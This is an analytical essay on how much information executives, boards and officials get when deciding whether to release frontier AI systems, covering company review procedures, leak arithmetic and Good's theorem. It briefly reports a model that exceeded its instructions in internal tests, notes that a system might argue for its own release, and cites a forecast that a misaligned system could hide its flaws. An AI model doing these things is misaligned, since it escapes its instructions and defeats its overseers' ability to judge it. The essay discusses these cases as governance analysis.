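# Restricting what decision-makers know when they judge whether to release an AI system

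## Who decides on releasing an AI system, and what are they told?

Companies that build advanced AI systems test them before releasing them, and someone then has to decide whether the results are good enough. Release means making an AI system available beyond the developer's own staff, whether to selected customers, to the public, or as files that anyone can download. The decision-makers are the executives, boards and, in some cases, government officials with authority to approve, delay or refuse a release. Few of them run tests themselves, so they rely on what others tell them. Much of that information comes from capability evaluations, which test what a system can do and especially whether it can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network.

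There are reasons to withhold some information from decision-makers. A detailed account of a dangerous capability is an information hazard, meaning a risk created by spreading true information, and it is more likely to leak as more people hold it. News of a rival's progress can make decision-makers rush, and facts irrelevant to safety can bias them. A capable enough system might also argue well for its own release. But people who know less may make worse decisions. Withholding information can also undermine democratic legitimacy, which requires that the people subject to a decision can recognise that someone had the right to make it and can hold that person to account. A decision loses that legitimacy if the public and its representatives never learn what it was based on. Much depends on whom a restriction affects, since keeping attack instructions from the public is very different from keeping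 a board from learning that they exist.

### The stages of release

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how a model moves from research through internal deployment to external deployment. During research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, computing environments that restrict what it can reach. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. External deployment is release in the sense above. A model needs a safety review to move on from each stage.

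Internal deployment comes before release and sometimes replaces it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define it in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. They argue that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies, and that a growing number may never be released. They also acknowledge that the public knows little about how companies organise internal deployment.

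Release comes in degrees. In a limited release, the developer picks the customers. On 5 November 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. A public release opens the system to anyone who signs up. In an open-weights release, people can download the weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, and run the model on their own machines.

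A company can cut off access to a model that it runs on its own servers, as Anthropic, the maker of Claude, did with its Fable 5 model in June 2026, but it cannot recall a model that strangers have downloaded. Evaluators therefore have to answer a harder question before an open-weight release, because users can retrain a downloaded model to remove its refusals. Under its rules, OpenAI tailors its tests to the access that users will have. If it plans to publish the weights, it retrains the model as an attacker might. It also counts publishing the weights among the changes that can make earlier safety reports obsolete. A decision-maker may need more information to approve an open-weight release than to approve a limited release of the same model.

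### Following one finding through OpenAI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that describes which dangers the company tests for and who acts on the results. A finding about Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing in the summer of 2026, illustrates the procedure in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI found significant advances in coding and cybersecurity in an internal evaluation and concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the framework's Critical level.

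The framework has two levels, High and, above it, Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if, with tools but no human help, it can find and exploit zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many hardened real-world systems. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal.

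Evaluators first run the model at its strongest settings, with the best available tools and in a variant that almost never refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. Every model the framework covers goes through a set of automated tests, and the evaluators compare the scores with thresholds that OpenAI has fixed in advance. The scores are proxies, because solving practice break-ins is only partial evidence that a model could carry out real ones. OpenAI treats any one-off result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Staff then compile the results into a Capabilities Report, together with any observations that should affect how a reader interprets them.

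Detail is the first thing lost as results pass from evaluators to decision-makers. Someone who watched Astra work through an attack would know where it got stuck, how close it came to succeeding, and whether another hour might have been enough. A score leaves this out, and the report includes it only if the person compiling it thinks it is worth mentioning. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since nobody above the evaluators could read all the logs.

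The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI whom top management appoints for one-year terms. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more evidence, such as attack exercises by human experts or third-party tests. If the model is over a threshold, the group also reads a Safeguards Report, which covers how severe harm could occur, the protections against each possibility, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group also considers what other companies have already released, then sends a recommendation upward with its reasons.

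The chair makes any final decision that the group needs, and the framework does not require the group to pass on minority views, so the office above it may be unable to tell a narrow split from a unanimous vote.

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision on whether to release the system and accepts whatever risk remains. The group's advice informs the decision but does not bind it, and OpenAI states that its leadership can decide without the group taking part. Information about uncertainty is the most likely to be lost at this stage.

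OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how it complies with laws in California and the European Union. In it, the company writes that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. This policy is cautious, but it means that an executive who is told only that a model is "Critical" cannot know whether the model broke into nearly everything or the tests were too weak to tell. The executive would want more safeguards in the first case and better tests in the second.

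The board comes next, through its Safety and Security Committee. The committee gets "visibility into processes" and may review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse the decision. These powers are strong, but the framework does not require anyone to send the committee the Capabilities Report routinely. What its members learn about a result like Astra's therefore depends largely on what they ask for, and they have to know there is something to ask about.

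Governments have no fixed role in this procedure. For Astra, OpenAI said that it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model's cyber capabilities before deployment. Outside testers who use the model see some of the detail that the company's own summaries leave out. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that in November OpenAI also agreed to let four independent evaluators work with its internal systems. Under its governance framework, the company writes a model report for each system that the new laws cover. It also records why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Recording those conditions is useful because it keeps some of the uncertainty on record after the decision.

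The public is told last and gets the least information. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the evaluations in each category, its reasons for the decision and any other decisive context, but it may redact or summarise to protect intellectual property or safety. In August 2026 the public had been told little more about Astra than that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level. By 1 September, *Path to Astra* had named it OpenAI's first model at that level, and AFP reported the start of its rollout two days later. Employees, who are outside the decision chain, may request a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information.

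It is hard to judge how far this procedure still describes OpenAI's practice. The published text is version 2, from April 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but no successor seems to have appeared by December. In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level, and that it would halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards to match. GPT-6 Cyber went to customers in November with a Critical rating. Version 2 does not specify those safeguards, but OpenAI may well have done so elsewhere. Its November post mentions new safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and stricter evidence requirements during training.

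### Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since 8 July, gives decision-makers a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. The report covers all publicly available models and any internal models that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports. Releasing a model does not by itself require a new report. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis only when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

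Anthropic's specialists draft the report. Colleagues then check it for weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and deployment. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that helps choose the board's members.

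Dissent has a better chance of being heard at Anthropic than at OpenAI, because a specialist who thinks an evaluation was too easy can write so, and the comment reaches the board with the report. But the board and the trustees receive all this only after the two executives have decided. As an exception, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models impose the risk anyway. To guard against the same argument, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change before it relaxes its safeguards in response to a rival's dangerous release, and it must keep its own protections stronger than the rival's.

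Anthropic gives the unredacted final report to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to all regular-clearance staff. The company notes that employees with the full text can object if they think the public version leaves out too much. If the public report on one of its most capable models is heavily redacted, an outside body also conducts a review.

The information these readers receive matters more now than it did under the first version of the policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally defined capability levels with matching protections and committed to pausing if it could not put the protections in place in time. A director could check a result against one of those levels while knowing fairly little. In its current recommendations for the industry, Anthropic instead asks for a strong argument that a system is safe, reasoning that nobody can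 yet specify in detail which tests and protections will be needed. Readers need much of the evidence behind such an argument to judge it.

### A release that OpenAI refused

The clearest recent case of a developer deciding against release because of internal evidence is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release to the public in October 2026. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dropped the plan. In internal tests, the model sometimes did things that its instructions did not permit. In its November post, OpenAI named the model as one it was holding back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

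So the procedure can stop a release, even weeks before launch. The public has learned much less about this decision than it would have learned about an approval, because the disclosure promises in the Preparedness Framework cover major deployments and OpenAI publishes its detailed assessments only when a model launches. Outsiders can see that OpenAI held the model back, but not how often the model overstepped, how serious the cases were, or whether the advisory group and the chief executive agreed. This is unfortunate, because a refusal shows where a company's limits lie, and other developers could use the information.

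A company that decides not to release a model may still deploy it internally. OpenAI has a separate review for internal deployment and says that it monitors every such deployment in which a model uses tools.

### Governments join the decision

Under both companies' frameworks, people inside the company make the final decision on a release. Two episodes in the United States in 2026 showed that government officials could also make that decision.

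On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, sent Anthropic an export control directive. Its central demand was to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national", as quoted in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence and security think tank RUSI. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days. Anthropic cut off all its customers rather than sort them by nationality.

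The order's stated grounds were the protection of technologies essential to national security and a dispute over a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. RUSI calls the flaw "perceived", and the company and the government evidently disagreed about it. After a G7 meeting later that month, news emerged that the White House and Anthropic were working on a framework for assessing how severe such flaws are, which suggests that they had no shared way to do so when the letter was sent. The order also meant that if a foreign national on Anthropic's staff was testing either model for safety, that work had to stop, which would have made the next report to the executives less informative.

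Within weeks, officials stepped in at OpenAI too, this time before the release. The Information reported that the chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners at the federal government's request. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later if all went well. He presented the arrangement as the best way to reach a wide release as soon as possible. Officials were therefore deciding who could have the model, which requires knowing about the customers as well as the model.

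One episode was formally a command and the other a request, but the difference may be smaller than it looks, since a company that has just watched a competitor lose its whole market overnight has good reason to agree to a request. An executive order from early June adds a standing arrangement under which companies may give the US government early access to models above a classified threshold. RUSI considers this new because access depends on criteria that no outsider can see. Once officials approve or block releases, they are decision-makers too, so what they know also matters. They may have intelligence that the company lacks, but they don't have all of the company's test results.

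### Kinds of restriction

Confidentiality means that people who hold information may not pass it on. Anthropic, for instance, lets outside reviewers publish their criticism of a Risk Report but forbids them to disclose details such as a model's size or architecture. A need-to-know rule limits who receives information in the first place, giving it only to people whose task requires it. For example, the engineers who build a filter against cyberattacks see the working attack code, but the sales team does not. Redaction means removing passages from a document before a given reader sees it, as when Anthropic cuts an account of its training methods from the public version of a report. The company promises to tell readers about each such cut and to try to give a brief reason.

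Sequestration means keeping specified information from decision-makers until they have decided, or keeping them away from people who might reveal it. For example, a company could require its advisory group to submit a finding on a model's dangers before anyone tells the group the planned launch date. Blinding is sequestration meant to stop a particular fact from biasing a judgement, as when experts grade answers from a new model and an old one without knowing which is which.

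Removing the launch date from a report is redaction for secrecy if the worry is that a reader might leak it, and blinding if the worry is that the date might sway the reader. The stated reason is therefore part of the restriction, and a sound argument for one purpose may not support the other. The reasons given in OpenAI's and Anthropic's published procedures are nearly all about protecting information from disclosure. Neither company has a rule that withholds facts from its executives to avoid biasing their judgement. The restrictions apply to staff, outside readers and the public, and the US government has added its own.

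| What the company or government withholds | From whom | Stated reason | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parts of published test results and safeguard descriptions | The public | Protection of intellectual property or safety | OpenAI |
| Highly sensitive parts of test summaries | Employees who request a summary | Sensitivity of the information | OpenAI |
| Passages of Risk Reports | The public and, to a lesser extent, most staff | Legal duties, intellectual property, public safety, privacy | Anthropic |
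| Model architecture, cost and size | Readers of outside reviews | Confidentiality of proprietary details | Anthropic |
| The threshold for early government access to a model | Everyone without clearance | Classification | RUSI |
| Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own staff | National security and a disputed jailbreak | RUSI |

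## Does telling fewer people keep a dangerous capability secret?

Most of these restrictions are based on the idea that a secret is safer when fewer people know it. This is obviously true of some secrets. Whether it justifies keeping decision-makers uninformed depends mostly on what the secret is and how many people already know it.

### What an imitator can learn

*Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, sorts information hazards into types. The most familiar is the data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An AI system's weights, or attack code the system has written, would also be data hazards.

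An idea can be hazardous even without the details needed to carry it out. Bostrom's example of such an "idea hazard" is the atomic bomb, because merely showing that one could be built made others more likely to try and to succeed. He also describes "attention hazards", where pointing out an especially potent way to do harm helps an adversary choose among countless options, even if the method is already published.

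An AI developer deciding whether to pay for a very large training run doesn't know whether the model will justify the cost. News that a rival's model can break into well-defended networks removes some of that doubt and shows which skills are worth training for. If a company redacts its methods from a report but confirms the result, it therefore deals with the data hazard and leaves the idea hazard in place. This is the strongest security argument for restricting what decision-makers know, because it applies to the result itself, which is what they most need to know.

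This kind of secrecy mainly delays the spread of a capability. Bostrom suggests that a country may be unable to use secrecy to keep its military technology more than about one generation ahead of its enemies', and that leaks may speed up as the gap grows. Even a few months' delay can be valuable if defenders use it to repair software. But Bostrom writes that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, and that clumsy suppression can reveal to an adversary that an idea is valuable.

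### Compartments inside companies

Companies also limit who knows about a project. The best-documented example is OpenAI's "information tenting". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which relays a Financial Times report, employees can work only on projects they are specifically cleared for. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, staff could discuss it only with colleagues who were also cleared. The company also keeps internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approves a connection.

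City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that the separation between projects applies even to senior staff, and that the system has frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. The evidence for all this is fairly thin, because the Financial Times relied on unnamed people close to the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). Those people said the tightening sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, so the main worry seems to have been commercial copying. OpenAI may have changed the system since.

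### The arithmetic of leaks

Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it before it stops mattering. If people behave independently, the chance that all *n* of them keep it is 0.99^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is 18% for 20 people and 87% for 200. Telling ten more decision-makers raises the chance to 26% if 20 people already know, but only to 88% if 200 do.

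| People who already know | Chance that each one leaks | Chance of a leak | Chance after telling ten more | Increase (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1% | 18.2% | 26.0% | 7.8 |
| 100 | 1% | 63.4% | 66.9% | 3.5 |
| 200 | 1% | 86.6% | 87.9% | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.0 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 18.1% | 19.0% | 0.8 |

So the security case for excluding the ten decision-makers is weak once hundreds of staff know, as they do with Anthropic's unredacted Risk Reports. If a leak and a bad release would do equal harm, and 200 people already know, telling the ten is worth the risk if it prevents at least one bad release in every 78 decisions. If only 20 people know, it has to prevent at least one in every 13 decisions.

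Nobody seems to have measured the leak rate, so the 1% is only an illustration. At 0.1%, a group of 200 would probably keep its secret, and a company could no longer say that the information was bound to get out. But telling ten more people would still add less than a percentage point to the chance of a leak. Ten people can never add more than ten times their individual leak rate, so anyone who wants to exclude them for security reasons has to show either that the existing circle is small or that these ten are unusually risky.

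Directors and officials might be more likely to leak than staff. Directors often have other jobs, officials talk to reporters, and both are attractive targets for spies. If ten of them each have a 5% chance of leaking, telling them raises the chance of a leak from 18% to 51% when 20 people already know, and from 87% to 92% when 200 do. A company with a small, disciplined team therefore has a good reason to be careful about telling its board.

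The assumption that people leak independently is also doubtful, because people in one company share managers, morale and computer systems. Suppose that half the time the staff are content and nobody leaks, and the other half each person leaks with probability 2%. The average is still 1%, but the chance of a leak among 200 people falls to 49%. Telling ten more people who share the same mood adds only about 0.2 percentage points. A fault in a shared computer system can also expose a secret, however few people know it.

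Compartments give people unequal access. Suppose a company divides 200 people into ten compartments of 20, and each person independently has a 1% chance of leaking. Each compartment's secret then has an 18% chance of leaking. The chance that something leaks is still 87%, but a typical leaker can reveal only a tenth of the whole. An executive who sees into all ten compartments can reveal everything, and with ten such executives, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%. The people with the broadest access are therefore the greatest risk, which is a better reason to restrict what decision-makers know than the number of people who share the secret.

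The risk of a leak is mostly a reason to withhold details. The release decision depends on whether a model broke into most of its test targets, how reliably it did so and how good the tests were, and an executive can know all this without receiving any of the attack code. Only a few engineers hold that code, and sharing it with more people would make a leak more likely.

Leaks also differ in how much damage they do. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers gain little from research if they could have made the discovery themselves or lack the skill to apply it. Most of the benefit goes to those in between, in what they call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. A working exploit may therefore be worth more to a moderately skilled criminal group than to a major intelligence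 agency.

Disclosure may also help defenders if they can act on it. Software makers can often write a patch within weeks and distribute it automatically, so early disclosure often works well for software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that the benefits of openness are probably smaller for AI research in general, where there may be no easy fix. A model that finds software flaws is a partial exception, because software makers can still patch the flaws it finds. Keeping the model's existence secret from the companies that would write those patches also does harm.

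### How the news of Mythos got out

In the arithmetic, a leak is something a person decides to do, but nobody decided to make the best-known recent leak of an AI capability. On 26 March, Nolan's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026) reported that Anthropic had a model it had not yet announced, Claude Mythos. The source was the company's own publicity material. Fortune's *Anthropic data leak reveals powerful secret Mythos AI model* (2026) describes a draft blog post in an unsecured data store that anyone could search.

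Two security researchers had found the store, according to Techzine's *Details leak on Anthropic’s step change Mythos model*, and Anthropic closed it to the public after Fortune contacted the company. Anthropic blamed "human error" in configuring its content management system. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) explains that a default setting had made uploaded files public, exposing nearly 3,000 of them. The draft described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and predicted that further models would find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond.

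Withholding the information from the board would not have prevented this, because whoever was drafting the announcement and the early-access customers testing the model already had it. A company that wanted to prevent a repeat would do better to check its default settings.

The reports mention no leaked weights or attack code, so Mythos is a test of the idea hazard, though a poor one. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) recounts that Anthropic officially announced the model on 7 April, only twelve days after the leak. About a week later, Anthropic said it was withholding the model from general release because it could find software flaws. Selected organisations got access through Project Glasswing. A public version, Fable 5, followed on 9 June, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

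Rivals therefore gained less than two weeks' notice of something Anthropic was preparing to tell them itself. At least one rival didn't need that notice to get started. The Decoder reported at the time of the leak that OpenAI had already finished pretraining a major system of its own, which is the first and largest stage of building a model. Forrest, a lawyer who writes about technology, expects other developers to match Mythos because in AI "someone may get there first, but others catch up". If so, knowing that a capability exists may help an AI company much less than it helped a government wondering whether an atomic bomb was possible.

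### Why well-meaning people leak

Some leaks are deliberate, and the leakers may sincerely believe they are doing good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse situations in which any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone. Each person estimates the step's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. A harmful step is therefore taken if just one person, the most optimistic, overestimates its value enough to think it beneficial.

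If *p* is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful step for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* people acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The same formula applies to leaks. In one of the paper's examples, the harm is as large as the typical error in people's estimates (one standard deviation). Each person then has about a 16% chance of making that mistake, and with four people the chance that at least one acts is about half.

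In this model, each person's chance of leaking, *p*, depends on how obvious the harm is. If the harm is three times the typical error, *p* falls to about 0.13%, and the chance of a leak is only 24% even with 200 people. So conscientious staff may be good at keeping working attack code secret. They are much more likely to disagree about whether the public should know that a dangerous model exists.

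The same reasoning applies between companies. If five developers have a similar model and four decide that releasing it would be reckless, the fifth can still release it, and secrecy inside the other four doesn't prevent that. The opposite problem occurs when anyone can block an action, because the most pessimistic person then decides. A company that gave each of its directors a veto over release would have this problem.

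Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the people involved could pool their evidence and reasoning, submit to a vote or a recognised authority, or each demand a wider margin before acting alone. They acknowledge that pooling evidence is awkward when the dispute is about whether to disclose it. Still, a board that hears the competing views and votes on them is the kind of institution they have in mind, and it can't do that job unless someone tells it what the dispute is about.

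Deferring to the group has its own risks. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether their principle would have done good overall in the past. Their hardest case is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with security clearances presumably thought he should not. A critical reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful defiance may be more memorable than failed defiance, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. A handful of famous cases probably can't settle this. The practical lesson for a company may be to give worried employees an internal body they trust to hear them, so that going to a reporter isn't their only recourse.

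### Kantrowitz's case for openness

Arthur Kantrowitz, a Dartmouth engineering professor who had run a research laboratory, thought that secrecy also weakens the people who practise it. In his essay *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), whose title comes from the physicist Niels Bohr, he argued that in a long peacetime rivalry a democracy gains more from openness than its adversaries do. Edward Teller, who helped to develop the hydrogen bomb and was hawkish on defence, quoted Bohr to make a similar point in *Secrecy in Science* (1987).

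Kantrowitz distinguishes ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished errors", which powerful people have reason to protect, whether for prestige, politics or money. In open science, outsiders attack cherished errors at meetings and in journals. Critics inside a secret project can't appeal to outsiders, so the dispute becomes a political fight that the better-connected side tends to win. This matters most for ambitious projects, where planners can't foresee the mistakes and people have to find them along the way.

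He also thinks that secrecy gradually corrupts institutions. People learn to use it to hide failure or outmanoeuvre a rival office, and the habit spreads as others see it succeed. A new organisation whose members still have the habits of open science can escape this for a while, which is how he explains the successes of secret research in the Second World War. His argument therefore allows for short periods of secrecy, and it also allows for narrow secrets, such as the positions of submarines or the design of a particular missile decoy.

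Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), objected to open research in cryptography because it might show other countries that their codes were insecure. Kantrowitz points out that this worry makes sense only if those countries' secret agencies would miss what a handful of mathematicians could find working openly. If foreign agencies have such blind spots, the NSA may have them too. An AI company may also have them if only its own staff test a model.

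But the essay offers few other cases and cites very little. The history of cryptography also includes evidence against its argument, since the NSA appears to have known about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers, years before academics published it. Private companies routinely develop products in secret without obvious decay, and some government laboratories have done secret work for decades. Such organisations might have done even better in the open, so these cases don't refute Kantrowitz, but they do cast doubt on his claim that the damage keeps growing. If the harm from secrecy is steady, a company could reasonably accept it for as long as the secret is worth protecting.

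The narrower point about cherished errors doesn't depend on that claim. A planned launch date, or a safety method that an executive has championed, can become a cherished error if it turns out to be wrong. Whoever restricts knowledge of the project also limits who can point out the mistake.

### The missing critics

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, applied a similar argument to AGI, which he defined as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after it first existed, but predicted that their leaders would want to keep AGI secret for longer because they would fear a public backlash, rivals speeding up and being shut down.

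A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. Any outside expert could leak the secret, so they would consult few. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is that the people in charge believe the system is safe when it has goals its makers did not intend. He also thinks some failures of this kind would lead a capable system to hide the problem, so the group might not get another chance to notice its mistake.

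He once believed that openness would make a dangerous race worse. He changed his mind because he came to think that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out even if the American public didn't. On this view, secrecy keeps a capability from people who might have objected without keeping it from the spies it is meant to stop. He notes that the Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

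Part of this forecast looks too pessimistic so far, since OpenAI disclosed its worry about Astra weeks before the rollout, though it gave outsiders little evidence they could check. But Kokotajlo was writing about systems that could automate a company's own research, and companies would be more tempted to stay quiet about those.

Kokotajlo proposes keeping the weights secret while letting the public know what the latest systems can do and watch and criticise the people making the hard decisions. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to the models that a company uses internally. With that many people, someone would almost certainly leak something about what the models can do, which is why he would make that information public from the start. The researchers could not leak the weights because they would never have them.

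Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, likewise treats openness about capabilities separately from openness about source code, data or safety techniques. He finds the short-term effects of more openness mostly beneficial in expectation and the longer-term effects complex. Kokotajlo says he is not confident in his own proposal and accepts that it would let some bad actors learn things sooner. His case for telling the whole world depends on rivals already knowing, or already racing as hard as they can. The case for telling a company's board requires much weaker assumptions, because telling directors that a model is dangerous helps imitators only if the news gets out.

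## Can people decide better by knowing less?

Directors who would never leak a secret might still be better off not hearing it, if hearing it made them decide worse. This is provably impossible for one idealised kind of decision-maker, but the proof depends on conditions that often fail when a company decides whether to release an AI system.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good published the proof in 1967, in a three-page note called *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. The note answered the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on more evidence should be a better guide than one based on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out Good's answer and shows that Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage had each reached a similar result before Good.

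Good imagined someone who holds beliefs as probabilities, revises them correctly when new evidence arrives, and always takes the option with the highest expected payoff. Good proved that if this person can make an observation at no cost before choosing, the expected payoff of looking first is at least as high as that of choosing straight away, and higher if some possible result would change the choice.

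The reason is simple. Someone who chooses without looking has to pick one action to cover every possible result. Someone who looks can pick a different action for each result, and is still free to pick the same one every time. If *f*(*j*, *k*) is what action *j* adds to the expected payoff when the result is *k*, the proof comes down to the inequality

Σ*ₖ* max*ⱼ* *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ max*ⱼ* Σ*ₖ* *f*(*j*, *k*).

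Suppose some executives care about everyone a release would affect, and think there is a 20% chance that their system is dangerous. Releasing it is worth +10 if it is safe and −100 if it is dangerous, and withholding it is worth 0. Without a test, releasing it has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so they withhold it.

Now give them a free test that catches 90% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

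| | Passes | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe (80%) | 72% | 8% |
| Dangerous (20%) | 2% | 18% |

Releasing the system if it passes adds 0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = +5.2 to the expected payoff. Releasing it if the test flags it would add 0.08 × 10 − 0.18 × 100 = −17.2, so the decision-makers withhold it. The best policy is therefore worth +5.2, compared with 0 for withholding the system untested and 8 for using a perfect test. A pass lowers the chance of danger from 20% to 2.7%, below the one in eleven (about 9%) at which release breaks even.

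A test too weak to change the executives' decision is useless but, as Good's theorem implies, does no harm if they know how weak it is. If the test still flags 10% of safe systems but catches only half of the dangerous ones, they should withhold the system even if it passes. A pass should change their decision only if the test catches more than 64% of dangerous systems. If they believe that it catches 90% when it actually catches 50%, they will release the system whenever it passes, at an average value of 7.2 − 10 = −2.8, which is worse than having no test.

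So the guarantee holds only when judged by the decision-maker's own understanding of the evidence. An executive who hears that a model "passed" without hearing how hard the test was may be worse off than one who hears nothing. But the executive could also fix this by learning more about the test.

Good also applied his result to evidence already in hand, since looking something up is a kind of observation. A board committee passes up the same benefit if it could demand a report on a model's capabilities but doesn't. The result assumes that reading the evidence takes negligible time and effort, which is a reason to give directors a good summary rather than all the logs.

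*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's unqualified conclusion "clearly false". The proof requires, for example, that looking at the evidence doesn't change the facts that determine the payoff. Real people also misjudge evidence, which is why other fields sometimes withhold information from the people making a judgment. But even if an executive were perfectly rational, knowing more could lead to a decision that is worse for everyone else, because the theorem concerns only the payoff of the person deciding.

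### When the firm bears only part of the harm

Suppose a release would cause expected harm of 50. The firm expects to bear 20 of this, through lawsuits and lost customers, and other people bear the remaining 30. The firm's profit from the release is equally likely to be 10 or 28.

If the firm doesn't know what its profit would be, it expects 19 from releasing the system, which is less than the 20 it gets by withholding it, so it withholds. If it finds out, it releases the system whenever the profit is 28. This happens half the time, and each time the firm gains 8 and other people lose 30. Learning about its own profits therefore harms other people more than it helps the firm.

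If the higher profit is 34 instead of 28, the average profit is 22, so an ignorant firm always releases the system. An informed firm holds back when the profit is 10, which is half the time, so in this case the information protects other people.

| Possible profits | What the firm knows | What the firm does | Firm's expected gain | Others' expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 or 28 | Only the average (19) | Withholds | 0 | 0 |
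| 10 or 28 | The actual profit | Releases half the time | 4 | 15 |
| 10 or 34 | Only the average (22) | Always releases | 2 | 30 |
| 10 or 34 | The actual profit | Releases half the time | 7 | 15 |

The firm does better with the information in both cases, as Good's theorem implies. Whether blinding the firm helps other people depends on what it would do without the information. If it would withhold the system, news about profits can only push it towards release, whereas if it would release the system, the news can only hold it back.

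Whether to hide revenue forecasts from the people deciding on a release therefore depends on what they would do without them. A company that has paid for an enormous training run and has customers waiting probably leans towards release. Hiding the forecast from its executives would then either change nothing or remove an occasional reason to wait. Hiding the forecast makes more sense where the company's rule is to refuse release unless there is a case for an exception, because a lucrative contract could tempt executives to make one.

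Evidence about danger works differently from evidence about profit. In the earlier example of the 90% test, suppose the firm gets the full +10 from a safe release but bears only 20 of the 100 in harm from a dangerous one. Without the test, release is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = +4 to the firm, so it releases the system even though doing so is worth −12 to society. With the test, the firm releases the system only if it passes, which is also what society would want. Releasing on that basis is worth 6.8 to the firm and 5.2 to society.

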